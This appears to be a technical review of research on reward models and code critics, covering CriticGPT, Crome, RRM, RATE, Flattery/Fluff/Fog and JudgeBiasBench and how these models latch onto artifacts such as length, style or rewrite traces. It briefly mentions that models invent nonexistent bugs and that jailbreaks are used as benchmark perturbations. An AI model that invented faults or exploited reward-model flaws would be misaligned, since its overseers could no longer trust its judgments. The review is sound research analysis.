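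Critics also report bugs that don't exist. In one of the paper's samples, ChatGPT was asked for a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`, and its code checks whether the path starts with `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly flags that a similarly named directory, such as `/safedir2`, would pass. It then criticizes the function for opening files only for reading, which was a reasonable choice, and warns of "unintended vulnerabilities".

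Models invented problems and made nitpicks much more often than people did on both sets of bugs. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, and people working with CriticGPT fell between people and models working alone. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the inserted bug, so a reward based only on catching it would encourage long lists of complaints. OpenAI told contractors to favor accurate and concise critiques in the overall rating, so the reward model could learn to penalize such lists.

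### Synthetic and real bugs in later work

CriticGPT's inserted bugs were harder for people to find than its natural ones, but whether inserted bugs are harder depends on how they are made. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two kinds in code that describes computer hardware. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a natural bug written by a code-writing model, and a version in which a program had changed a single operator. Twelve language models reviewed one version at a time and missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 inserted ones. A flipped comparison is often visible on its own line, while a model's natural mistake sits in code written to look right.

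In the same study, the reviewers rejected correct code 325 times and accepted buggy code only 59 times across the full set of 114 designs. Mahmud hadn't trained any of them on inserted bugs, so training like CriticGPT's can't be the only cause of false alarms. Some correct verdicts were also made for the wrong reasons. Llama 3.3 70B labeled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. CriticGPT's contractors guarded against this by checking whether a critique named the actual bug.

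*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a far larger difference. The F1 score, which combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that are correct, was 0.847 with synthetic bugs and 0.066 on real samples alone. The synthetic bugs were short and familiar, with one per sample. None of this was true of the real ones, so the drop reflects much more than whether someone inserted the bugs deliberately.

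McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert more natural bugs. *BugPilot* (2025), which produces training data for programs that repair code, gives a reason for caution, because the bugs a model introduced when told to lacked variety and were typically much simpler than real ones. *BugPilot* got harder bugs by asking the model to add a feature and keeping the attempts that broke an existing test. These are natural errors, and the tests identify them without a person's help.

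Research on training bug detectors supports the same conclusion. *RXSynth* (2026) cites a study by Alrashedy and colleagues in which synthetic bugs chosen for their similarity to real bugs made better training data than a larger unfiltered set. In another setting in that study, pretraining on the full synthetic set lowered performance.

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test of training on inserted bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates correct programs from incorrect ones and can be used to score new code. They did not train a critic. Earlier work found such a direction by comparing a benchmark's reference solutions with models' failed attempts, but these differ in style as well as correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore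 made small edits to the reference solutions, such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b`, and kept the versions that failed the tests. In some experiments they added rewritten versions with the same failure, to make variable names and layout less useful as cues.

On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the direction learned from these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with high accuracy, but it didn't transfer to choosing the correct program from the benchmark's own candidate solutions. Directions learned from the failed attempts did much better, with 71% to 77% accuracy at identifying the correct program out of four in the best setup. Part of that success may come from differences in who wrote the programs, because those training pairs matched a reference solution with a model's attempt. A controlled experiment on arithmetic and Sudoku compares injected and natural errors more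 cleanly.

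## Crome: one quality lowered at a time, with ties as a control

A reward model trained only on damaged responses can lower its loss by reacting to traces of the editing, because nothing in the data penalizes that. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds pairs that penalize it. Its method, Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling), makes preference pairs by having a language model raise or lower one quality of a response at a time. Tie pairs teach the reward model to ignore other differences. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, released the paper in June 2025. A 2026 version with the same title (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, has more experiments and leaves out the theory.

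### Five attributes per question

Crome starts from an existing preference dataset and uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to expand it:

1. Gemini reads a question with its chosen and rejected responses and names five attributes that matter for a good answer.
2. For each attribute, it lists five things that would strengthen or weaken it.
3. It rewrites the rejected response five times, improving a different attribute each time, and the chosen response five times, worsening a different attribute each time. The prompt tells it to leave everything else unchanged.
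4. A last prompt asks whether only the intended attribute changed. Rewrites that fail this check drop out.

Each improved version counts as better than the rejected response it came from, and the chosen response counts as better than each of its worsened versions.

In the paper's main example, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. Gemini names accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. The chosen response is a table that covers greenhouse gases and changes in land use and explains how each causes warming. Gemini worsens it in five ways:

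| Attribute | Worsened version |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", and cleared land "becomes smoother" |
| Completeness | Both description cells are empty |
| Clarity | No mention that the gases trap heat, and no example about forests |
| Format | Running text instead of a table |
| Conciseness | The same table with filler and repetition |

Several of these edits change more than one attribute. The version with worse clarity mostly lacks information, which makes it less complete. The wordy version adds that trees absorb sunlight and that reflecting this sunlight instead causes warming. This contradicts the previous sentence's claim that cleared land reflects less sunlight, so the response is also less accurate. Both versions passed the check.

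The rejected response ends with a reference to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist. All five improved versions drop this line, whichever attribute they were supposed to improve. The versions that improve accuracy, completeness and clarity are also longer than the rejected response, so a reward model trained on them could learn to prefer length.

### The causal graph

Srivastava and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram of which things influence which. It divides the features of an answer $A$ to a question $Q$ into causal attributes $C(A)$, such as accuracy, and spurious attributes $SP(A)$, such as a habit of opening with "Sure!". The graph makes three assumptions:

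- The question determines which attributes are causal. Format matters in the example because the user asked for a table.
- The question and the causal attributes together determine the true quality, $R^*(Q,A) = f^*(Q, C(A))$. Once they are known, the spurious attributes add no information about quality.
- Spurious attributes can still correlate with the question and with the causal attributes. These correlations may change with a different writer or labeler, whereas the relation between causal attributes and quality stays the same.

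An ordinary reward model takes the whole answer as input and can learn from both causal and spurious attributes. There are far too many spurious attributes to list and block directly, so Crome edits only the causal ones. But the graph allows the two kinds to influence each other, so an edit can change both. For example, a more complete answer may also be longer. The tie pairs are meant to deal with these side effects.

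### Tie pairs under an unrelated question

To make a tie pair, Crome takes two responses to the same question and places them under an unrelated question. In one example, both responses discuss the themes of *The Chances*, a comedy by John Fletcher. The new question asks a programmer about the difference between RS232 and RS485, two standards for sending data over a cable. Neither response helps answer it, so the reward model should score them equally. If it scores one higher, it is rewarding something other than a good answer. When one response is a rewrite of the other, that could be any trace of the rewriting.

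Training combines both kinds of pair in one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preference pairs}} \log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{tie pairs}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, and the weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the experiments. Both versions of the paper have an extra minus sign before the tie term, which must be a misprint because it would reward unequal scores. The first sum is the Bradley-Terry loss, which falls as $\Delta$ grows. For a single tie pair, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 1.13 at a difference of 2 and 2.02 at 4, whichever response scores higher.

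The toy reward model with two features shows how well this could work. Suppose again that quality registers at a quarter of the strength of an artifact. Without ties, training to a margin of 4 left the model with a probability of only 0.56 of ranking a natural-error pair correctly. Now add one tie pair for every preference pair, and let the two responses in it differ only in the artifact. The preference pairs push the artifact's weight $w_c$ up and the tie pairs push it down, and the two forces balance when

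$$\sigma(w_c) - \tfrac{1}{2} = \sigma(-\text{margin}).$$

At a margin of 4, $w_c$ is about 0.07 instead of 3.76. The weight on quality has to make up the difference, which takes much longer training but raises the probability on a natural-error pair to 0.98.

Unlike the toy model, a real network can satisfy every tie pair and still use the artifact. It can learn to check relevance first, give all irrelevant responses the same low score, and use the artifact only to rank relevant ones. The tie pairs don't penalize this rule because the artifact never appears in a relevant response there, and the probability on natural errors stays at 0.56.

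The same rule also prevents a possible harm. A false statement about greenhouse gases is still false as an answer to a question about cables, so the tie label trains the reward model to overlook a real fault. This does no damage if the model overlooks faults only in irrelevant responses. But a model that makes this exception can also keep relying on artifacts when it scores relevant ones.

### Filtering with a plain reward model

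Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In the ICLR version, the rewrites and the ties each add ten times that number. Filtering then cuts the total to about 3.5 times the size of the original dataset. In the June version, the ties add only as many pairs as the original dataset, but the main results are the same, so the change looks like a corrected description rather than a new experiment.

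The filter uses a reward model trained only on the original pairs. It keeps a new pair if the model's predicted probability differs from the label by more than 0.2, where a tie counts as 0.5. This removes preference pairs that the model already gets right with at least 80% confidence, and ties that it already scores as nearly equal.

The filter concentrates the ties on biases the plain model already has, such as a preference for long answers. But the plain model was never trained on Gemini's rewrites. If rewriting leaves a new trace that doesn't affect the plain model, the filter discards the tie pairs that would have trained Crome to ignore that trace. The ties may therefore protect better against artifacts in UltraFeedback than against artifacts of the perturbation.

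### RRM: responses borrowed from other prompts

The tie pairs build on an earlier method by a team different from the Lius behind RM-Bench and Skywork. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RRM*, which first appeared in September 2024, made a "robust reward model" without rewriting anything. They paired responses with prompts from elsewhere in the dataset and labeled the results by three rules:

- If both responses were written for the prompt, the original label stands.
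- If only one was, that one wins, even if it was the rejected response in its own pair.
- If neither was, they tie.

In the paper's illustration, every chosen response is in bold type. One question asks what RAM stands for in computing, and the chosen response is "Random Access Memory" in bold, while the rejected response is "Royal Air Maroc" in plain type. A reward model could rank such pairs by the bold type alone. RRM adds a pair in which "Royal Air Maroc" beats a bold "Central Processing Unit", because it at least answers the question about RAM. It also adds a tie between the bold "Central Processing Unit" and a plain "Ground power unit", since neither is about RAM.

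Each original pair yields fourteen new pairs, eight with a winner and six tied. In the eight with a winner, a feature found only in the dataset's chosen responses appears equally often in winning and losing responses.

RRM counts more things as artifacts than Crome does. Its causal graph treats anything that can be seen in the responses alone, without the prompt, as an artifact. As with the response-only test, this includes genuine faults, such as arithmetic errors. That may be why RRM's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on RewardBench's Reasoning category, while it rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on Chat Hard and from 80.6% to 84.2% on average. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that artifacts affect mathematics and code less.

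They also tested the method on a planted artifact. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM. They then added the phrase at random to some new responses and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The ordinary model picked responses with the phrase more often than the RRM did. This is good evidence that re-pairing reduces reliance on an artifact, at least for a fixed phrase.

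The ties contributed little to RRM. Language models trained with its scores had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 when RRM's training data included ties and 51.7% when it didn't. Their MT-Bench score was slightly higher without ties (8.44 against 8.31).

### RewardBench results

Crome trained most of its reward models from Gemma 2 9B, in two forms. A pairwise model reads both responses together and predicts which is better, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each one separately. It trained the plain models only on UltraFeedback and the RRM models on UltraFeedback plus re-paired responses. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

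| Reward model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, plain | 81.22% | 97.90% | 63.64% | 77.48% | 85.88% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.54% | 97.12% | 71.05% | 74.70% | 87.27% |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.84% | 97.54% | 72.30% | 87.14% | 94.39% |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 79.14% | 97.26% | 58.85% | 69.30% | 91.17% |
| Bradley-Terry, RRM | 83.46% | 97.21% | 69.15% | 73.13% | 94.35% |
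| Bradley-Terry, Crome | 85.46% | 96.28% | 65.83% | 84.05% | 95.70% |

These figures are the same in both versions of the paper, though the abstracts differ. The June abstract reported gains of up to 5.4 points on average, with 13.2 and 7.2 in two categories. The ICLR abstract gives 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1. The June numbers match a single run, and the ICLR numbers match the averages in the table.

Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from Safety, and in the pairwise model also from Reasoning. On Chat Hard, Crome scored 1.0 to 3.3 points below RRM in three of the six combinations of base model and training form. It also scored 3.3 points below RRM when a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, did the rewriting. About half of Chat Hard tests whether a response answers the right instruction. RRM trains directly on pairs in which a relevant response is preferred to an irrelevant one, and Crome has no such preference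 pairs.

Crome's overall lead isn't explained by extra data or by the rewriter's own judgment. Srivastava and colleagues gave RRM 50% more training data, and its average stayed at 82.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.0% when it judged the RewardBench pairs itself, about three points less than the reward model trained on its rewrites. The choice of attributes matters too, since results were clearly worse when the team had the responses rewritten along five surface attributes (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice).

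Crome's lead depends on the data. With 20,000 pairs from the Skywork mix instead of UltraFeedback, Crome averages 90.4% across the four categories, RRM 88.6% and the plain model 85.4%.

Crome's reasoning results are less favorable on RewardBench 2. It scored 63.6% overall, compared with 62.0% for RRM and 58.0% for the plain model. It did best of the three on factuality, leading the plain model by 6.5 points and RRM by 9.5, and on safety, leading RRM by 9.3 points and the plain model by 11.8. But on mathematics, where the wrong answers are natural errors, it scored 61.8%, below RRM (66.1%) and the plain model (63.9%). It also did worst of the three on precise instruction following. The differences on mathematics amount to only a few questions, so they are weak evidence of harm. Still, Crome's 94.4% on the original Reasoning category doesn't show that it is good at finding mathematical mistakes,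 especially since the mathematics pairs there set human solutions against machine-written ones.

### reWordBench and best-of-N selection

*reWordBench* (2025) alters RewardBench items in ways that shouldn't change which response is better, for example by paraphrasing them, adding spaces around punctuation, or appending a random Twitter handle. Its researchers found that all the top reward models they tested were brittle under such changes. They also trained more robust models by adding to the loss a regularization term that encourages consistent scores. The benchmark's data weren't public, so the Crome team rebuilt it from the description.

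On the rebuilt benchmark, the pairwise models averaged 60.0% (plain), 64.7% (RRM) and 72.7% (Crome). Much of Crome's gain comes from jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) rather than from greater robustness. In the comparison that the paper breaks down by type of change, Crome leads RRM by an average of 9.1 points over 23 changes. Four of these changes put a jailbreak in front of a harmful question. Crome leads by 51, 50 and 28 points on three of them, which accounts for 5.6 of the 9.1 points, and by only 2 points on the fourth.

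Crome led by 5.6 points on paraphrased items, about the same as on the unaltered RewardBench. But Crome scored 31 points lower than RRM on one change, which pastes the incorrect code, which never runs, after the correct code.

A fairer measure of robustness is the share of its accuracy that each model loses when the items change. The plain model lost 21.8%, RRM 21.5% and Crome 19.8%. Crome is therefore slightly more robust, but its higher score on the changed items comes mostly from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

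Another test of whether the models rely on length uses the 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct response is at least 100 tokens shorter. Crome was right on 83.2% of them, RRM on 67.7% and the plain model on 63.5%. This may partly repeat the Safety result, since refusals are usually short and harmful answers long. The paper doesn't break the pairs down by category.

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. This is a harder test than a benchmark of fixed pairs, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model. With 32 responses per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 44.8% of the time and the plain reward model's pick 21.9% of the time, and called the rest ties. The results against RRM were almost the same. With four responses, Crome won 28.1% to 13.9%, so its ratio of wins to losses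 was about two to one at both sample sizes.

Crome's picks were also safer. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, harmful requests succeeded 39.4% of the time when Crome chose from 32 responses, compared with 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for the plain model. But the rate rose for all three when there were more responses to choose from, and Crome's was only 32.2% with two.

### Rewrites with and without ties

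The ICLR paper's chart of tie variants bears most directly on whether perturbed pairs teach artifacts by themselves. Srivastava and colleagues trained one model on the attribute rewrites alone and four others that added some kind of tie. Besides ties under an unrelated question, they tried two alternatives:

- Paraphrase ties pair a response with a reworded copy.
- Aligned ties rewrite the rejected response so that its content matches the chosen one but its style stays the same. The question stays the same as well.

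The paper states that every variant with ties outperformed the rewrites alone. The numbers on its chart don't bear this out. In the order of the chart's legend, the gains over RRM in percentage points are:

| Added to the original pairs | RewardBench | Chat Hard only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute rewrites alone | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Rewrites and unrelated-question ties | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
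| Rewrites and paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Rewrites and aligned ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Rewrites and a mix of unrelated-question and aligned ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

This reading of the chart fits the two results stated in the text, that unrelated-question ties did best on RewardBench and that aligned ties did best on reWordBench. Only the mix did better on both benchmarks than using the rewrites alone. Paraphrase and aligned ties made no real difference on RewardBench, and unrelated-question ties, which Crome adopted, scored about a point lower than the rewrites alone on reWordBench.

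The rewrites alone account for most of the improvement. They raised accuracy on RewardBench from about 81% to 86% and on reWordBench from 60% to at least 73%. If these pairs had mostly taught the reward model to detect perturbation, its accuracy on altered text should have fallen, or at least not risen by 13 points. This is evidence against the strong claim that perturbed pairs without a control teach a reward model little besides artifacts.

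These scores can't rule out the weaker possibility that the reward model learned to recognize Gemini's attribute rewrites, because neither benchmark contains any. A direct test would measure whether the model trained only on rewrites consistently prefers either original responses or harmless Gemini rewrites of them. The paper reports no such test.

Unrelated-question ties also have a narrower benefit than removing artifacts in general. Their entire 1.9-point gain on RewardBench comes from Chat Hard, which improved by 7.7 points, probably because they force the reward model to use the question. The same two responses have a winner under one question and tie under another, so a model that uses only the responses can't fit both labels. But the model can still rely on artifacts when it ranks two relevant responses.

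Aligned ties provide better evidence that a reward model trained on rewrites alone still relies partly on wording. They keep the original question, so a reward model can't satisfy them by treating irrelevant responses as a special case. Accuracy on reWordBench was 3.3 points higher with them than with rewrites alone. The chart doesn't break the gain down by kind of change, and if it again came from the jailbreaks, it has more to do with safety than with wording.

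### Ideal edits in the theory

The June version includes a theorem about why attribute rewrites should work. It treats every attribute as either present or absent and assumes that true quality depends only on causal attributes, alone or in pairs. An ideal edit reverses one causal attribute and leaves all other causal and spurious attributes unchanged.

Under these assumptions, spurious attributes are identical in a response and its rewrite, so they cancel, like any shared feature, when the reward model compares the two. With $k$ causal attributes, $\ell$ spurious ones and $m$ rewritten examples, the error in the estimated coefficients $\hat\theta$ is at most

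$$\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_2 \le c\,\|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1\left(\frac{4}{k}+\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right),$$

where $\theta$ contains the true coefficients, $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ leaves out a few of the largest, and $c$ is a constant. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm. With five causal attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 increases the second term by only about 40%.

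The constants in the proof make the guarantee weak. There, $c$ is $4\sqrt{2}$, and $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ leaves out fewer than $k/80$ coefficients. With the five attributes that Crome uses per question, $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ leaves out none, and the bound is at least 4.5 times the combined size of all the coefficients, which is larger than the error from estimating every coefficient as zero.

The theorem's more basic problem is that it assumes edits never change spurious attributes. The paper contradicts this elsewhere, explaining that Crome needs ties because edits do change some of them. The theorem therefore covers only the case in which ties would be unnecessary. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged in June that perfect edits are hard to achieve. The ICLR version drops the theorem, except for a stray remark about its error term, and changes the description of the method from "grounded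 in" a causal model to "inspired by" one.

### Gemini's style as a provenance cue

Crome also departs from the ideal of having one model write both responses. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, before Gemini 2.0 Flash existed, so every preference pair that Crome adds contains another model's response and Gemini's rewrite of it. Traces of Gemini's style could therefore reveal which response is the rewrite.

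Making both improved and worsened versions should offset this. Gemini's version wins when it improves the original and loses when it worsens it, so with equal numbers of each, its style doesn't predict the label. If Gemini's version lost in 70% of the pairs and won in 30%, the weight against its style would settle at $\tfrac12\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.42$, by the formula for reversed cues from OffsetBias. The reward model would then prefer the other model's text about 60% of the time between two equally good responses. With a 90% to 10% split, it would do so 75% of the time.

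Crome generates equal numbers of improved and worsened versions, but the check and the filter can remove more of one kind than the other. In the global warming example, all five worsened versions passed the check and one of the five improved versions failed. The paper doesn't report how many of each kind remained in the final data.

Even a perfect balance would cancel only the habits that Gemini shows in both tasks. If Gemini exaggerates when told to make a response worse, as in the brighter sky example, the exaggeration appears only in rejected responses. Crome tries to correct for this by pairing an original and its worsened version with an unrelated question and labeling them a tie, but the reward model can still learn to penalize exaggeration in relevant answers.

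One form of aligned tie addresses the problem more directly. Gemini restores a worsened response to its original quality, and the restored version is labeled a tie with the original for the same question. The label neither rewards nor penalizes any writing habit that remains after both rewrites. RATE, a method for measuring what a reward model responds to, uses the same idea. The weakness of aligned ties is that the two responses must match in content. Srivastava and colleagues found that they didn't match perfectly, and where they differ in quality, the tie label is wrong.

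## RATE: rewriting both responses to cancel the rewriter's artifacts

A model that edits a response to change one attribute usually changes others too. If a developer asks it for a longer answer, it may also fix the spelling and add headings. If a reward model then scores the longer version higher, the difference reflects both the added length and the tidying. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes having the same model undo its change, then comparing the rewrite with the reversed version, since the model wrote both. The method is meant to measure what existing reward models respond to, but the same problem arises in any training pair that sets an original against a rewrite.

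### Three estimates of one effect

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a reward model $R$ values length. Let $w=1$ for a long response and $w=0$ for a short one. The simplest method, which the paper calls naive, involves no rewriting. It takes an existing dataset with $n_1$ long and $n_0$ short responses and compares their average rewards:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(y_i).$$

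This goes wrong if the long responses also tend to be more helpful, because the estimate then credits length with the effect of helpfulness.

Rewriting avoids that problem by comparing versions of the same response. Let $\text{Re}(y,w)$ be the rewriter's version of $y$ with the attribute set to $w$. For a short response $y$, the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates are

$$\hat\tau_{\text{single}} = R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(y), \qquad \hat\tau_{\text{double}} = R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)).$$

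For a long response, the rewriter shortens it and then lengthens the result, and the estimate is still the long version's reward minus the short version's. RATE averages the double-rewrite estimates over the dataset.

To see when the unwanted effect cancels, divide the other features of a response into $z$, which the rewriter leaves alone (such as the topic), and $\xi$, which it may change (such as spelling and formatting). Assume that the reward is a sum, $R = A(w,z) + B(\xi)$. If the original has features $\xi$, the first rewrite $\xi'$ and the second $\xi''$, then

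$$\hat\tau_{\text{single}} = A(1,z) - A(0,z) + B(\xi') - B(\xi),$$
$$\hat\tau_{\text{double}} = A(1,z) - A(0,z) + B(\xi') - B(\xi'').$$

The first two terms are the effect of length. The remaining terms cancel on average in the double-rewrite estimate if $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution, even if the two differ in individual pairs.

The proof therefore assumes that the reward is additive, so that tidy formatting adds as much reward to a short answer as to a long one. It also assumes that the rewriter leaves the same kinds of artifacts whether it is lengthening or shortening, and on the second pass as on the first. This second assumption is doubtful for rejected responses, since a model may write quite differently when told to make a response worse.

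### An example with invented rewards

In this invented example, a reward model gives an answer 2.0 points for its content, 0.2 for being long and 1.0 for the tidy formatting that the rewriter always adds, so the true effect of length is 0.2.

| Original | Reward of original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single estimate | Double estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, untidy | 2.0 | 3.2 (long) | 3.0 (short) | 1.2 | 0.2 |
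| Long, untidy | 2.2 | 3.0 (short) | 3.2 (long) | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The single-rewrite estimate is one point too high when the original is short and one point too low when it is long. These errors would cancel in a dataset with equal numbers of each. With three short originals for every long one, the average estimate would be 0.7.

Now suppose the rewriter tidies less when it shortens, so the formatting of its short versions adds only 0.6 to the score. The short second rewrite then scores 2.6 instead of 3.0, which raises the double-rewrite estimate for the first row to 0.6, three times the true effect.

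### Tests of the estimators

An example from the paper resembles the first row. ArmoRM, an open reward model, gave a reward of 0.134 to a Reddit answer that begins "Pros for ssd's". It gave 0.174 to GPT-4o's longer version and 0.163 after GPT-4o shortened that version. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from something other than length.

The appendix prints eight randomly chosen examples from the same dataset, with all their rewards. The single-rewrite estimates average 0.019 and are all positive. The double-rewrite estimates average 0.002, and three of the eight are negative. Eight examples are too few to determine how much length affects ArmoRM's reward, but Reber and colleagues also found that the methods gave substantially different estimates on the full data.

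One test of RATE against a known answer used a sentiment classifier as the reward model. The classifier scores how positive a movie review is, so length should have almost no effect. The test used selected sets of reviews in which the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate of length's effect rose with this correlation, while RATE's stayed close to zero. In a similar test of how much ArmoRM values helpfulness, the naive estimate again shifted with the data. The single-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate was only somewhat more stable, so this test is better evidence for rewriting in general than for the second rewrite.

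RATE showed that the naive method overstated the length bias of FsfairX, the reward model that Park and colleagues started from to build OffsetBias. OffsetBias training removed the remaining length bias but produced a model that penalized complexity. This is consistent with the risk of training on pairs in which the rejected response is usually the more elaborate one.

The second rewrite can also make an estimate worse. In one example, an original labeled as negative calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. GPT-4o changed this to a "wonderful example" and then, when told to reverse the sentiment, to a "disappointing example". The three versions received rewards of 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051, so the estimated effect of positive sentiment rises from 0.002 with one rewrite to 0.052 with two. The second rewrite didn't restore the original sentiment because the negative label didn't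 fit the original text. Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by hand and advise using only datasets in which the attribute is well defined.

### Flattery, Fluff, and Fog

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct application of RATE's double rewriting to preference data. It studies five features that reward models and judges may overvalue: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. To make each test pair, GPT-4o answers a question, rewrites the answer to magnify one feature, and then rewrites the result to reduce that feature. The test compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original answer.

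Each feature had 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair. Four reward models trained on the Skywork mix scored the same pairs, and their scores conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For the version with more jargon, the rates were 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people. The models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often.

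The second rewrite doesn't always just reverse the first. The prompt for undoing vagueness calls for more depth on the single most relevant aspect, which changes what the answer covers. The printed prompt for undoing structure is a copy of the one for sycophancy and doesn't mention lists. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, but it makes the structure test hard to interpret.

To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs with a single rewrite rather than a double one. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, leaving the chosen response unchanged. They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary pairs.

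On average, conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The table gives the change for each feature in percentage points:

| Feature | Preference for the magnified version | Conflict with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
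| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. The reward models ended up rewarding every feature less, including structure and sycophancy, which they hadn't overvalued before. Always rejecting the response with a given feature trains a reward model to penalize that feature, whether or not the model had overvalued it. Tie pairs like Crome's would instead push the feature's weight toward zero.

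General accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same, and fell by roughly 0.9% when the researchers trained on length, jargon and vagueness together.

GPT-4o rewrote every new rejected response and none of the chosen ones, so the reward models could have learned to penalize GPT-4o's rewriting. Because GPT-4o wrote both versions in each test pair, such a penalty can't explain the gains on vagueness and jargon, but the test couldn't detect it either. The test also doesn't rule out a narrower artifact, because the researchers used the same prompts to magnify the features in training and testing. As with Crome, the study lacks a needed comparison of original responses with neutral rewrites.

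*RewardExplainer* (2026) also rewrites only one of the two responses. GPT-4o adds a suspected bias to the rejected response while keeping its meaning.

### JudgeBiasBench

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which also rewrites both responses, but in a different way. It starts from human-labeled pairs. For seven style features, including length, confident tone and attractive formatting, Gemini 2.0 Flash removes the feature from the chosen response and adds it to the rejected one. Gemini rewrites each response once, so the artifacts common to all its rewrites should largely cancel, although traces of the opposite instructions remain. A stronger Gemini model discards pairs whose order of quality seems to have changed. Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 remaining pairs and found the order intact in 97.

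The benchmark covers five other biases without rewriting, for example by adding a statement of the writer's gender or race to the chosen response. Its main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong. Some verdicts also change from wrong to correct, so the net change in accuracy is a useful second measure:

| Judge | Original accuracy | Correct verdicts lost | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Net change in accuracy |
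|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | −2.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | −4.9 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 79.8% | 20.6% | 499 | 230 | −9.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 | −14.2 points |

(The last three are reward models, which can take only nine of the twelve tests.)

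Much of the instability in the best judges goes in both directions, with some verdicts becoming wrong and others becoming correct, and the newer Skywork model's net loss is too small to distinguish reliably from chance. A perturbation can change a close verdict even if the judge has no consistent preference for the added feature. The last reward model in the table has almost the same original accuracy as the newer Skywork model, but its net loss is more than nine times as large, so accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor predictor of how a judge will handle rewritten ones. Even the newer Skywork model lost 20.4% of its correct verdicts when the worse response had the more attractive layout.

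Zhou and colleagues also trained judges to resist these biases. For the style features, they left the chosen response alone and had GPT-4o write additional rejected responses that contained subtle errors and had the feature. The results for two reward models suggest a side effect:

| Base model and training data | Original test pairs | Rewritten test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary pairs | 77.0% | 56.9% |
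| Qwen2.5-7B, with OffsetBias | 77.4% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with new rejected responses | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary pairs | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with OffsetBias | 78.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with new rejected responses | 77.2% | 83.7% |

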